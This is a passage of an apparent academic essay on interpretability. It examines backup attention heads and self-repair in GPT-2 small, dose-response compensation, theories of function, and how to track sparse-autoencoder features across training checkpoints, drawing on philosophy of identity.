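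To measure a direction's contribution at a given dose, the researchers first set the core to that dose. They then replaced the direction's activation with the value it takes on the matched prompt, where the core carries an equally strong signal for the opposite answer, and recorded how far the margin for the right verdict fell. A positive contribution, E, means that the direction was supporting the right verdict, and a negative one means that it was opposing it. Between +1 and −1, the contribution roughly followed a straight line:

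E(λ) = own + γλ

The term "own" is the contribution that remains at dose 0, and γ is the strength of the link to the core. If γ is negative, the direction contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. If γ is positive, it contributes less, and they call it a relay. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions (52 counterweights and 16 relays). Of the other 13, seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cut-off.

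Neuron 13033 in layer 27 of the Qwen model has an "own" value of −1.790 and a γ of −1.162. In the intact model, it lowers the margin for the right verdict by about 2.95. Removing the core's signal, at dose 0, reduces that effect to 1.79, which recovers 1.16 of the margin even though the neuron still lowers it. The neuron also lowers the margin at dose −1 and raises it only at −3, the next dose the researchers tried.

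The researchers fitted each line to three doses and then tested it on two new ones, +½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. The new doses lie between the original ones, so the test is better evidence that the response is smooth than that it is straight. Joining neighbouring measurements, without assuming a law, gave about a quarter of the lines' error. A quadratic curve did better still, though the curvature was slight. Past −1, the responses levelled off and the linear law no longer held.

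The main experiment is also narrow in scope, covering one kind of question and reading the answer at one token. The 52 to 16 split depends on the choice of directions, since the researchers considered only those with an obvious link to words about truth.

### The backup heads on the dose scale

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law on GPT-2 small and the name task, for which other researchers had already labelled the heads. They took name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and used 300 pairs of prompts that differed only in which name was the right answer. Ten heads of the published circuit are in later layers and can respond.

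| Head | Usual label | γ | Follows the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Yes |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | Yes |
| 11.6 | Backup | −0.058 | Yes |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | No |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 | No |
| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 | No |

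Five of the seven backups follow the law. The exceptions, 10.6 and 10.1, have slopes too close to zero to measure reliably. Head 11.10 fails because its response is curved. It receives much of the core's signal through 10.7, and when the team controlled 10.7 along with the core, 11.10's response straightened.

These results depend somewhat on the analysis. With a different reference value, all ten heads pass. When the team refitted the lines without the intact model, two of the reachable heads stopped passing, and one head in an earlier layer, which the core cannot affect, started to pass.

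The slopes suggest that most of the compensation came from weaker suppression. Going from dose +1 to dose 0 raises the contribution of head 10.7 by about 0.89, compared with 0.31 for the five backups together. McDougall and colleagues attributed a smaller share to the negative heads, but they measured direct effects, which add up across heads. A total effect includes a head's influence on later heads, so the totals for 10.7 and the heads after it overlap.

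The dose scale also shows that the usual ablation, which replaces a name mover's output with its average, is imprecise. The typical dose is about 0, as intended, but the dose fell outside the range from +1 to −1 for 8% of prompt pairs with head 9.9 and 40% with head 9.6. This may explain some of the scatter that Rushing and Nanda found, although they studied other models and general text.

### Does an ablation recruit anything?

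Ahmad and colleagues conclude that compensation releases a coupling that was already active and recruits nothing new. They argue mainly from the shape of the response as the signal falls. A component that switches on should stay at its resting value until the signal falls far enough and then rise, whereas a coupling that was already active should give a straight line.

The two-unit circuit is a counterexample. With the cue on, A is normally 1, and on the matched input, with the cue off, it is 0. A dose of λ therefore sets A to (1 + λ)/2. Unit B takes the value 1 − A, and on the matched input it stays at 0 throughout the range, so its contribution is

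E(λ) = 1 − (1 + λ)/2 = ½ − ½λ

This is an exact straight line with "own" at ½ and γ at −½, so B qualifies as a counterweight. But B is zero on every input in the intact circuit, so it has no effect there to oppose A's. It contributes only when something happens to A, and researchers would normally call that a dormant backup.

Neither a straight line nor a negative slope can therefore rule out a dormant backup. The contribution at rest, own + γ, helps distinguish a dormant backup from a component that only counteracts the core. If a component only counteracts the core, "own" is 0. It opposes the verdict at +1, contributes nothing at 0, and supports the original verdict at −1, because it is then opposing a reversed signal. For a dormant backup that responds in proportion, "own" equals −γ, so its contribution at rest is 0.

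The fitted values of Ahmad and colleagues contain examples of both, and of other patterns:

| Component | own | γ | E at rest (λ = +1) | E with the signal removed (λ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 21, neuron 4049 | 0.000 | −0.011 | −0.011 | 0.000 |
| Qwen, layer 27, neuron 13033 | −1.790 | −1.162 | −2.952 | −1.790 |
| Mistral, layer 24, neuron 4907 | +0.095 | −0.093 | +0.002 | +0.095 |
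| Mistral, a direction in head 22.20 | +0.302 | −0.083 | +0.219 | +0.302 |
| Unit B in the two-unit circuit | +0.500 | −0.500 | 0.000 | +0.500 |

The Llama neuron is a tiny but almost pure counterweight. The Qwen neuron opposes the verdict partly because of the core and partly for other reasons. Both fit the account of released opposition. The first Mistral neuron looks like B, since its line passes almost exactly through zero at rest and rises from there. That zero is an average over true and false statements, so the neuron may still be active on one or both. The direction in head 22.20 supports the verdict at rest and supports it more when the core weakens, although its line fits less well. Ahmad and colleagues call directions whose resting role and slope conflict like this "hybrid", but still count them among the 52 counterweights.

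Head 10.0 on the name task is another example. Its slope is negative, but it is hard to describe it as working against the name movers, because it is one of the original name movers and helps to produce "Mary" in the intact model.

The backup heads' contributions in the intact model suggest that they are dormant. McDougall and colleagues found no large negative effect in those contributions, and Gong and colleagues found that scores based only on the intact model identified the backups poorly. The best of these scores reached 0.665 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their own method, which measures how much a head's importance grows once the name movers are removed, reached 0.941. This evidence is not conclusive because a head with little direct effect could still reduce the model's support for the answer through other heads.

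A threshold would be better evidence that something switches on, but the existing data might not show one. Each point on a line is an average over hundreds of prompt pairs. If a component switched on abruptly at a different dose for each pair, with those doses spread evenly over the range, the averages would still fall on a straight line. Plotting the response for individual pairs would show any such jumps.

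Unit B's threshold is exactly at the resting point, so B stays at zero if A rises above 1, while a true counterweight would oppose the stronger signal more. Ahmad and colleagues used no dose above +1, so they did not make this comparison. Doses above +1 would push the core beyond its usual values for the prompt, but so do their doses of −3, −5 and −7.

They also use the weights to argue for a standing coupling. The more closely a direction's input weights line up with the core's output, the larger its slope tends to be, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. On the name task, only the weights that determine where a head attends showed this pattern, which agrees with McDougall's finding that name movers turn the backups' attention away from the name. The weight pattern is good evidence that the link exists before any ablation, but a dormant backup needs such a link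 too. Unit B, which reads A through a fixed weight of −1, would pass the same test.

The claim is right about the coupling, as it almost has to be when the network's weights do not change. But the coupling's effect in the intact model varies. Head 10.7 and the large Qwen neuron were already opposing the signal, and an ablation removes that opposition. Most of the backups on the name task seem to do little until the name movers are ablated. It is fair to call this "recruitment" as long as the word refers to activity.

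### What stays the same when the weights do

An ablation changes the input to head 10.10 but not its weights. For any input, the head would still attend to the same positions and write the same vector, so its dispositions are unchanged. As evidence of this, Rushing and Nanda report that the backup heads sometimes move names in ordinary text when nothing is ablated. The backup heads also begin to move names on the name task when the researchers give them the residual stream that the name movers normally read.

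The backups could already move names, and after the ablation they do so on prompts where the name movers used to do it. No component has changed its function, so it is misleading to say that the function moved from the name movers to the backups, or to ask whether it stayed the same through a change. Researchers can instead ask how closely the backups' contribution after the ablation resembles the name movers' contribution before it, which compares different components in two runs of the same network.

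Often the output partly recovers although no component has taken on the lost work, so there is no replacement to compare with the original. This happens when normalisation amplifies the remaining logits or when head 10.7 has less to suppress. Asking which part of the network is now the name mover makes sense only for the heads that start supplying the name, not for the 39% of the repair that comes from the negative heads.

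Cases with fixed weights also show how to apply two of the identity criteria. Head 10.10 activates differently after the ablation, so comparing its firing profile before and after could suggest that it has become a different feature or mechanism. Researchers can compare firing profiles only if they record them under the same conditions. Causal role has a similar problem if it covers only what a component does in the intact network, because B in the two-unit circuit would then have no role until A was removed. If B's role includes what it would do under each intervention, that role is B = ReLU(p − A) both before and after the removal.

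Almost all of these studies measure logits, so claims about features need separate evidence. McGrath and colleagues point out that a later layer might restore the answer's logit without restoring the features that the ablated layer would have supplied. For example, suppose an attention layer raises the logit for "baseball" and also writes a feature for "this is about sport" that later layers use. If that attention layer is ablated, another layer could restore the logit but not the sport feature. The model would still answer "baseball", and only a test of the later layers' inputs, or of another behaviour that depends on the sport feature, would reveal the loss.

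## Whether a backup component has the original's function

The backup heads in GPT-2 small are different heads from the name movers, so the two groups can share at most a type of function. Whether they do depends on how they relate in the intact model and on what a function is.

### Redundancy, degeneracy and backup

Redundant components do the same job in the same way, so any of them could replace another on every input. Degenerate components have different structures but can do the same job, possibly in different ways. A component is called a backup because its contribution grows when the primary component is removed. It can be either redundant or degenerate with the primary.

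Logic gates make the differences easier to see. Suppose components A and B each output 1 when a cue is present and 0 when it is absent. An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1, and an AND gate outputs 1 only if both are. Researchers can test a component by noising or denoising it. Noising starts from a run with the cue and gives one component the value it has without the cue, to see whether this disrupts the output. Denoising starts from a run without the cue and gives one component the value it has with the cue, to see whether this restores the output.

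Noising finds both components of the AND gate, because losing either one breaks the output, but neither component of the OR gate. Denoising does the reverse, because restoring one component is enough for the OR gate but not for the AND gate. Gong and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2025), who combined the two tests because standard circuit searches can miss OR-like paths.

Both tests can miss a backup. In the two-unit circuit from earlier, B is 0 even in the run with the cue, because A suppresses it. Denoising B therefore restores a 0, which has no effect. To find B, a researcher has to remove A and then disturb B.

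| Circuit | Noising one component finds | Denoising one component finds | Removing A, then noising B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR gate | Neither | A and B | Finds B |
| AND gate | A and B | Neither | Adds nothing, as the output is already 0 |
| Two-unit circuit | Neither | A only | Finds B |

In the OR gate, both components are active and either alone would be enough to produce the output. The two-unit circuit is instead a case of what philosophers call causal pre-emption, in which one cause produces an effect and thereby stops another from producing it. Suppose a guard switches on the lights in a room at dusk, and a sensor that would have switched them on a minute later doesn't trigger because they are already on. The guard lit the room, even though the sensor would have lit it without him.

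McDougall and colleagues found that the name movers turn most of the backups' attention away from the name, so the name movers are more like the guard than like one half of an OR gate.

### One rhythm from two circuits

Observing a system under one set of conditions cannot show whether its parts are redundant (interchangeable) or degenerate (different but able to produce the same behaviour), as Paclet and Duprat (2026) argue for the control of movement in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*. Redundant parts succeed and fail together, while degenerate parts should perform differently under some conditions, so a researcher has to vary the conditions to tell which they are. Counting the ways a system can produce a behaviour does not distinguish them.

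In 2021, for example, Powell et al. studied the rhythm that drives the gastric mill, the set of teeth in a crab's stomach. Two different stimuli set up two circuit configurations that produce similar rhythms. The hormone CCAP affects the two rhythms differently, even though it activates the same ionic current in the same neuron in both configurations. The sensory neuron GPR affects both rhythms similarly, although it acts through different synapses in each. A researcher who tested only GPR might have concluded that the two circuits were interchangeable, and one who looked only at where each signal acts would have predicted both results incorrectly.

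For the backup heads, the equivalent of the hormone would be a change to the prompt or to another part of the model that would stop them from copying the right name without stopping the name movers.

The answer also depends on what counts as the output. Paclet and Duprat give the example of two patterns of spinal cord activity that bend the elbow by 43 and 47 degrees. The patterns are equivalent if the output is roughly how far the arm bends, but may not be if it is the timing of each nerve cell's firing. On the name task, the negative head 10.7 suppresses "Mary" less, which helps to do the backups' job if the output is Mary's margin over John, but not if it is the vector that a head writes.

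Whether parts count as redundant or degenerate also depends on how finely one describes them. Paclet and Duprat discuss an illustration from a 2024 review in which any one of four inputs can make a neuron fire, like an OR gate. The review calls these inputs redundant. When the connections are weaker, only certain combinations of inputs make the neuron fire, and each combination behaves like an AND gate. The review calls these combinations degenerate, though only the connection weights have changed. The same difficulty arises with attention heads. All 144 heads in GPT-2 small have the same architecture and differ only in their weights and position, so if "structure" leaves out the weights, no two heads in the same layer could be degenerate.

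Paclet and Duprat adopt measures that Tononi and colleagues devised in the 1990s. These use mutual information, I, which is how much one learns about the output O from the state of some components while injecting noise into them. Redundancy is what the components convey separately, minus what they convey together:

R = I(A; O) + I(B; O) − I(A and B; O)

Degeneracy compares groups of every size with their proportional share of the total. With two components, only the single-component groups can differ from their share, so

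D = ½[I(A; O) + I(B; O)] − ½I(A and B; O) = ½R

With one primary component and one backup, the degeneracy score is always half the redundancy score, so it can't be used to distinguish degeneracy from redundancy. The scores can vary independently only with three or more components.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues designed their method, conditional co-ablation, to find components like B. It ablates each candidate head u twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the name movers, and scores the head by how much the effect grows:

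score(u) = E(effect of u after the removal) − E(effect of u in the intact model)

E measures the size of a change in the logits. If vᵢ is the change in token i's logit, pᵢ the token's probability in the intact model, and v̄ the average change weighted by those probabilities, then

E = Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)²

averaged over prompts. A head that matters equally in both conditions scores about zero.

They also proved that a dormant backup can be impossible to distinguish from an irrelevant head in the intact model. Let q be 1 while the primary heads are present and 0 after their removal, and let a be the backup's activation, which is 1 unless someone ablates it. Suppose the strength of the answer is

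q + (1 − q)a

In the intact model q is 1, so the strength is 1 whatever a is. Ablating the backup or slightly changing its activation therefore does not change the strength. An irrelevant head with the same activation would give the same results. After the removal, q is 0 and the strength equals a, so the answer depends entirely on the backup.

The formula expands to q + a − qa, which is symmetric in q and a. The primary heads would look just as irrelevant in the intact model by the same tests. The proof therefore describes an OR gate, and the labels "primary" and "backup" come from what the researcher chose to remove first.

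GPT-2 small is less symmetrical than this, but only by some measures. In the intact model, the three name movers directly add 2.52 to Mary's margin, and the eight backups together add 0.57. The total effects are much closer: ablating the name movers lowers the margin by 0.28, ablating the eight backups lowers it by 0.30, and ablating both groups lowers it by 1.30. A single backup looks nearly dormant, since ablating one lowers the margin by about 0.05 on average, but the group does not. Its total effect gives no reason to call it the backup of the name movers rather than the reverse. The reasons for those labels are the direct contributions and the name movers' suppression of the backups.

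The method scored 0.941 at ranking the documented backups, compared with 0.665 for the best standard score from the intact model. That still leaves room for error, because only eight of the 141 candidates are documented backups. The method's top eight included four of them.

These heads respond specifically to the removal of the name movers, rather than to any damage of similar size. Gong and colleagues tested this by searching 5,000 random sets of three heads and keeping the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the task and in overall change to the output. Removing these sets instead gave an average score of 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

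Another worry is circularity, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers. To address this, Gong and colleagues built a second reference set from the intact model alone. They chose heads that attend to the right name, have weights suited to copying it, and contribute little. Three of the five heads are documented backups, and the method scored 0.983 on this set.

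The proof covers only scores that treat each head by itself, so its scope is narrower than the phrase "invisible in the intact model" suggests. Gong and colleagues found that, in the intact model, measuring how closely each head's activity tracks that of the name movers reaches 0.93, and measuring how strongly each head attends to the right name reaches 0.96. Signs of the backups are therefore present before any ablation, in what the heads read and when they are active.

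Finding the backups also matters for judging whether a circuit is complete. Following Wang and colleagues, Gong's team calls a circuit complete if removing part of it has the same effect as removing that part from the full model. Incompleteness is the difference between the margin the circuit loses and the margin the full model loses. It was 0.47 for the circuit without backups, 0.24 when they added the method's top eight heads, and 0.50 when they added eight random heads instead.

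Adding heads to the circuit can narrow the gap even if they aren't the real backups. The smallest gap, 0.18, came from ranking heads only by their effect after the removal, and only one of the top eight was a documented backup. When the researchers removed the name movers and froze those eight heads at their pre-removal outputs, the margin fell by only 0.03, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups. So in the circuit with the smallest gap, the added heads' changes after the removal did almost none of the repair.

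The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. Across 12 tests involving four groups of heads, the score agreed in direction with independently measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

### Two theories of function

In *Functional Analysis* (1975), Robert Cummins defines a component's function by its causal role, regardless of its origin. A component has a function relative to an analysis of one of the system's capacities. The function is whatever the component can do in the system that the analysis uses to help explain that capacity. A heart pumps and makes a sound, but only the pumping helps explain how the body circulates blood, so the heart's function relative to circulation is to pump.

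In *Functions*, Larry Wright (1973) argues that a thing's function depends on its origin. X has the function Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Ruth Millikan (1984), in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*, defines an item's function as what its ancestors did that helps explain why they were copied. On this kind of theory, called a selected-effect theory, a malformed heart that has never pumped still has the function of pumping.

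Training might count as selection, as Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* On their view, the function of a configuration of weights is its role in reducing the training loss. They acknowledge that gradient descent changes weights in a chosen direction, whereas mutation is random, but they consider the difference irrelevant because both processes supply a goal and a standard of success. This fits Wright's definition of function better than Millikan's. The weights of an attention head in GPT-2 small may well have their values because of what those values do, but the head was not copied from an ancestor.

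### What it would take to be "for" backing up

Gradient descent adjusts a weight according to how a small change in it would affect the loss on the current training example. In Gong's formula, a small change in the backup's activation changes the answer by 1 − q times as much. While the primary heads work, q is 1, so this factor is zero and gradient descent doesn't adjust any weight that affects the answer only through the backup. It could therefore have selected a head for backing up only if the primary heads sometimes contributed too little during training and this head reduced the loss by making up the difference.

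If dropout silenced the primary heads on a tenth of training steps, the backup head would learn from those steps. It would then be there, in Wright's sense, partly because it covers for missing heads. But the model that showed the Hydra effect was trained without dropout, so compensation can arise without it. Much of the compensation in that model came from weaker suppression, so the result may not extend to backup heads.

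The backups could also have developed without dropout. They might have learned to move names on prompts where the name movers attend elsewhere, or early in training before the name movers were strong. Rushing and Nanda observed that the backups sometimes move names in ordinary text, which fits the idea that training rewarded them for doing so. In either case, gradient descent selected these heads for moving names, and their response to an ablation is a by-product. Under the selected-effect theory, they would then have the same function as the name movers, and backing up would not be their function. Telling these histories apart would require following the heads through training.

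### The argument and its objections

The case for saying that the backups have the name movers' function is short:

1. A component's function is the contribution it makes to a capacity of the system.
2. After the ablation, the backups make the contribution to answering "Mary" that the name movers made before.
3. So after the ablation, the backups have the name movers' function.

Premise 1 is a version of Cummins's theory, and a selected-effect theorist would reject it. Premise 2 is empirical and only partly true. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, which eliminated 2.52 of direct contribution. The backups' contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11, and that of the remaining 133 heads rose from −0.77 to +0.39, a gain of 1.16. So the heads known as backups supplied just under half of the replacement. The rest came from the other heads, partly because they opposed the answer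 less.

One objection is that the backups weren't doing this job before. But under Cummins's definition, a component's function depends on what it is able to do, and the backups' weights gave them this ability all along. The trouble with this reply is that the standard is very easy to meet. A chair that happens to stand behind a door would keep it shut if the latch broke. Relative to the door's capacity to stay shut without a latch, the chair has the function of holding it, though nobody would say that this is what the chair is for. The reply therefore works only if we specify the capacity. The backups contribute modestly to the intact model's capacity to answer "Mary", and much more to its capacity to go on answering "Mary" after it loses the name movers.

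The backups may also rely on different inputs, as unit B did when it read the second cue, and an experiment on typical prompts could miss the difference. On the name task, the evidence mostly favours a shared source. At the position where the model predicts the next word, the documented backups give an average of 0.19 of their attention to the right name, compared with 0.03 for other heads. Gong's ranking also held up on two other sentence templates, at 0.93 and 0.92. Neither result shows that the same earlier signals direct the attention of both the backups and the originals, and a more varied set of prompts might still reveal a difference.

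A backup component can have the original's function even if it only partly repairs the loss, just as a weak heart still has the function of pumping. A backup that restores half of the name movers' lost contribution can be doing the same kind of work with a weaker effect. But the recovered margin alone isn't enough to identify the function, because normalisation and weaker suppression also restore part of the margin without copying a name.

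Ablation is not a normal condition for the model, and the two theories differ most over whether this matters. Cummins does not require normal conditions, so on his theory the capacity to withstand damage counts as much as any other. Millikan explains functions by the conditions in which ancestors performed them successfully, and these presumably never included an output overwritten with zeros. The objection that ablation is abnormal is therefore strong against the claim that training selected heads to respond to ablations.

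This argument is weaker against the claim that the backups' response is part of how the model normally works. When Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers by only a quarter, the average damage from ablating a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062. Removing the name movers completely raised it to 0.104. This agrees with the smooth dose-response relationship that Ahmad and colleagues found. Name movers probably vary in strength by a quarter between ordinary prompts, and if so, the backups often compensate a little without any intervention.

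The argument succeeds, then, for causal-role function and for the backups that actually copy the name, since these do the name movers' type of work in the damaged model. It can't establish that this work was their purpose in the intact model, because that depends on how training shaped them.

### Head 10.6

Head 10.6, a documented backup, provides a test of this conclusion. In the intact model, it gives 0.29 of its attention to the right name but directly adds only 0.07 to the margin. After Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, its contribution rose to 0.21, while that of a randomly chosen head stayed at 0.01. Normalisation is unlikely to explain the threefold rise, since the documented backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance when the researchers held normalisation fixed.

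Before the ablation, head 10.6 was already reading the right name and slightly favouring it, with a contribution of 0.07. On Cummins's theory, the head therefore has the function of copying the name in both conditions, and the ablation increases how much it copies rather than giving it a new function. The small initial contribution also matters for the selected-effect theory, because gradient descent can adjust a head that affects the answer. Training could therefore have selected 10.6 for moving names without ever having selected it for replacing other heads.

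Even after the removal, head 10.6 contributes only 0.21, a quarter of the average name mover's 0.84. It has the original's function if that function is copying the remaining name, but not if it is supplying most of the support for the answer, which probably no single backup does. The three name movers did that as a group, and their nearest successor is also a group. However, Ahmad and colleagues measured almost no change in this head's total effect as the name movers' signal weakened, possibly because later heads cancel some of what it adds.

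### A search that found no backup

Models do not always have backup components. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied whether models predict a noun for a person or for a thing. "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a person, such as an engineer, while "The bridge was flooded by the" should be followed by something like a storm. The researchers compared the average logit of roughly 400 to 450 nouns for people with that of a similar number of nouns for things.

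They used a form of denoising to look for a circuit in GPT-2 small and in larger Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. They ran the "flooded" prompt, restored selected connections to their values from the "inspected" prompt, and measured faithfulness, the share of the gap between the two prompts that the restoration closed. The smallest circuits to reach 85% faithfulness contained about 2% to 13% of each model's connections.

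Punzo and colleagues then deleted each circuit and searched the rest of the model for a replacement. The best replacement had a faithfulness below 0.0005 in every model. When they deleted only the 20 highest-ranked connections and searched again, the best replacement had a faithfulness of at most 0.06. There was also little sign of self-repair. Ablating those 20 connections reduced faithfulness to between 0.01 and 0.06, whereas ablating every other set of 20 they tried left it at 0.58 or more.

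This is good evidence that these models had no second compact circuit that the same search could find. Punzo and colleagues note that a backup might be spread over many more connections, or might appear only with different data or a different measure. The search could also miss a backup if it takes the values it restores from a run of the intact model, because a backup that is silent in that run, like unit B, has no activity to restore. Since the weights stayed fixed, the result doesn't show whether retraining could bring the behaviour back.

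The deletion was also much broader than removing the name movers. One of the highest-ranked connections carries the input to the first MLP layer, and the verb's meaning seems to pass through this connection before later layers turn that meaning into a preference. Cutting it could deprive a later backup of the information it needs. Removing the name movers leaves the earlier steps intact, so the backups still receive the information they need to pick out "Mary". A comparable test for animacy would disable only the later layers that write the preference, leave the verb's path open, and check whether other components write the preference instead.

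## Following a feature through training

Retraining and fine-tuning change a network's weights, so a researcher who wants to know whether a feature survived has to find it again in the changed network. The same problem comes up in ordinary training, between checkpoints (saved copies of the network).

### Matching features and chaining the matches

Stecher and colleagues worked with Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. They used seven checkpoints of two models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, from the untrained network at step 0 to the finished one at step 143,000. At each checkpoint they trained a separate SAE on each of four layers.

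They then matched firing profiles from one checkpoint to the next using the earlier one-to-one rule, which maximises the total correlation and rejects pairs with a correlation below 0.5. A lineage ends when its feature has no match at the next checkpoint, and an active feature with no match at the previous checkpoint starts a new lineage.

Because the assignment maximises total correlation, a feature's match depends on the other features being matched. Suppose feature F correlates 0.9 with X and 0.8 with Y at the next checkpoint, while feature G correlates 0.85 with X and 0.1 with Y. Pairing F with X and G with Y gives a total of 1.0, while pairing F with Y and G with X gives 1.65. F's lineage therefore continues through Y, even though X resembles F more. Without G, it would have continued through X. This rule violates a condition many philosophers hold, that whether one thing is the same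 as another should depend only on those two things.

Stecher and colleagues focused on lineages that lasted for at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. They found 51 of these "persistent carriers" in the smaller model and 49 in the larger one. At step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, the carriers' firing profiles were already close to their final form, but their directions were almost unrelated to the final ones and approached them only gradually.

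The contrast partly results from how the researchers chose the features. A feature stays in a lineage only if its firing profile remains similar from one checkpoint to the next, but its direction can change freely. Matching features by direction and then checking how stable their firing profiles were would be a fairer test of whether direction or firing profile settles first.

The definition also favors early features, because a lineage must begin by step 40,000 to last the required four checkpoints. The study reports that all 37 of the smaller model's carriers present at every checkpoint after step 0 already existed at step 1,000, but that follows from the definition.

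Some of the stability in firing profiles may come from the text, which is the same at every checkpoint. Even in a network with random weights, activations depend on the input token, and SAE features can reflect this. At step 0, when the smaller model's weights were still random, the SAEs had 3,327 active features, compared with 2,408 at the end of training. Over a third of the eventual carriers were already weakly active.

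### Restoring the old directions

Stecher and colleagues also tested whether the late change in directions matters. In the finished 160-million-parameter model, they gave each carrier the direction it had at step 1,000 and changed nothing else. They measured the damage as the increase in the model's loss, in nats. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token.

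| Change to the carriers | 160M model | 410M model |
|---|---|---|
| Remove them | +0.90 nats | +0.52 nats |
| Restore their step-1,000 directions | +0.96 nats | +0.61 nats |
| Restore only the step-1,000 weights that determine when they fire | +0.58 nats | +0.44 nats |

An increase of 0.90 nats cuts the typical probability of the right token to about 41% of what it was. With their old directions, the carriers helped the smaller model no more than if they had been missing. The difference between 0.90 and 0.96 is too small to interpret, because the 95% confidence interval for 0.90 runs from 0.51 to 1.26.

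So an unchanged firing profile does not secure an unchanged causal role. The carriers in layer 2, the earliest of the four layers, fired on the same tokens as before, but the rest of the network could no longer use what they wrote. (Carriers in later layers may have fired differently, because the change in layer 2 altered their inputs.)

The damage from restoring the old directions doesn't show that the carriers had a different role at step 1,000, because the later layers had different weights then and may have used those directions well. If training had rotated a layer's directions and adjusted the next layer's weights to match, restoring the old directions would do great damage even though no feature's effects had changed. To compare the roles, a researcher would have to remove the carriers from the early network too and check whether the same predictions got worse.

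The team measured how much the loss increased when they removed the carriers at each checkpoint. In the smaller model, this increase grew over training, apart from a dip at step 120,000, which suggests that the network came to depend on the carriers more. The total loss doesn't show whether the network depended on them for the same things throughout training.

The test has other limits. Of the 51 carriers, 14 did not yet exist at step 1,000, so they had no earlier direction to restore. Nearly all of the damage came from the 19 carriers with the least interpretable activations, many of which respond to unreadable characters or fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean text. Removing these raised the loss by 0.91 nats, compared with 0.001 for the other 32, which include features for legal boilerplate and sentence openings. The test therefore provides little evidence about the sort of feature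 that most interpretability researchers want to follow. It also covers only two sizes of one model family, trained on one body of text.

### Why a chain of matches is not identity

Identity is transitive (if A is B and B is C, then A is C), but matching above a threshold is not, as earlier examples showed. If the average is subtracted from each firing profile and the result is treated as a vector, the correlation between two profiles is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. With a threshold of 0.5, matched profiles can be up to 60 degrees apart. Two steps of 60 degrees in the same direction make 120 degrees, which corresponds to a correlation of −0.5. After two accepted matches in a row, the correlation between the first and third features can therefore be as low as −0.5.

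In general, if each of n successive correlations is r, the lowest possible correlation between the two ends is

cos(n × arccos r)

as long as the total angle is no more than 180 degrees. A correlation of 0.9 corresponds to 25.8 degrees, so four steps can add up to 103.4 degrees, which gives a correlation of about −0.23. To guarantee a correlation of 0.5 across the five steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000, every match would have to be at least 0.978.

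Real firing profiles can't reach the negative values, because SAE activations are never negative and are mostly zero. Two features that never fire together have a correlation just below zero. The drifting feature described earlier reached that point through matches of about 0.6, but matches above 0.9 can get there too, in four steps. Suppose a feature fires on legal text at first and gradually switches to medical text, with each kind making up 1% of the test tokens:

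| Checkpoint | Strength on legal text | Strength on medical text | Correlation with previous checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Each match is far above the threshold, yet by the fifth checkpoint nothing is left of the original firing profile.

Derek Parfit drew a similar distinction for people in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Many memories, intentions and beliefs strongly connect someone to their self of yesterday, but they may have few such connections to their self of forty years ago. Strong connectedness therefore isn't transitive and can't be what makes someone the same person. Parfit defined psychological continuity as overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Continuity is transitive, but it can link earlier and later selves who have almost nothing in common. A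 match between checkpoints is like connectedness, and a lineage is like continuity.

David Lewis took a different approach in *Survival and Identity* (1976). He imagined that Methuselah lived for 969 years and that his mental connections faded completely after 137. On Lewis's view, many overlapping persons shared Methuselah's body, each lasting no more than 137 years. The equivalent for features is to require every member of a lineage to match every other member directly. With a threshold of 0.5, the example above would then contain three features, at checkpoints 1 to 3, 2 to 4 and 3 to 5. This keeps dissimilar features apart, but the counting is strange because all three features are present at checkpoint 3, where the SAE has only one.

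A simpler remedy is to report the chain along with the direct correlation between its two ends. Stecher and colleagues did this for their carriers, and since the profiles at step 1,000 already correlated highly with the final ones, the carriers can't have drifted as the feature in the example did. Without such a check, whether a feature counts as the same one depends partly on how often the researcher saved the network. The five checkpoints in the example form a single lineage, but if only the first and last had been saved, the legal feature would count as having ended and a medical one as having begun.

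A chain of matches also doesn't show that the earlier feature helped to produce the later one. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) established that particular training samples affect when attention heads form, by removing or repeating those samples and checking whether the heads formed later or earlier. A similar experiment for a lineage of features would suppress a feature early in training and check whether its supposed successor still appears.

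### The ship of Theseus

According to Plutarch, the Athenians preserved the ship of Theseus by replacing its planks as they decayed, and philosophers disagreed about whether it was still the same ship. Thomas Hobbes made the puzzle harder in *De Corpore* (1655) by supposing that someone had kept the old planks and put them back together in the same order. There would then be two ships with a claim to be the original.

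Suppose that at checkpoint 4 a new feature appears that fires only on legal text, as the original legal feature did. The assignment still continues the original's lineage through the feature that is turning medical, because that feature has a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.71 for the new feature. At checkpoint 5 the lineage contains the medical feature, while the new feature has the original firing profile. Someone studying how the network developed would want to follow the lineage, but someone who wanted to carry forward the original's label, "legal text", should attach it to the new feature.

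### Splitting and merging

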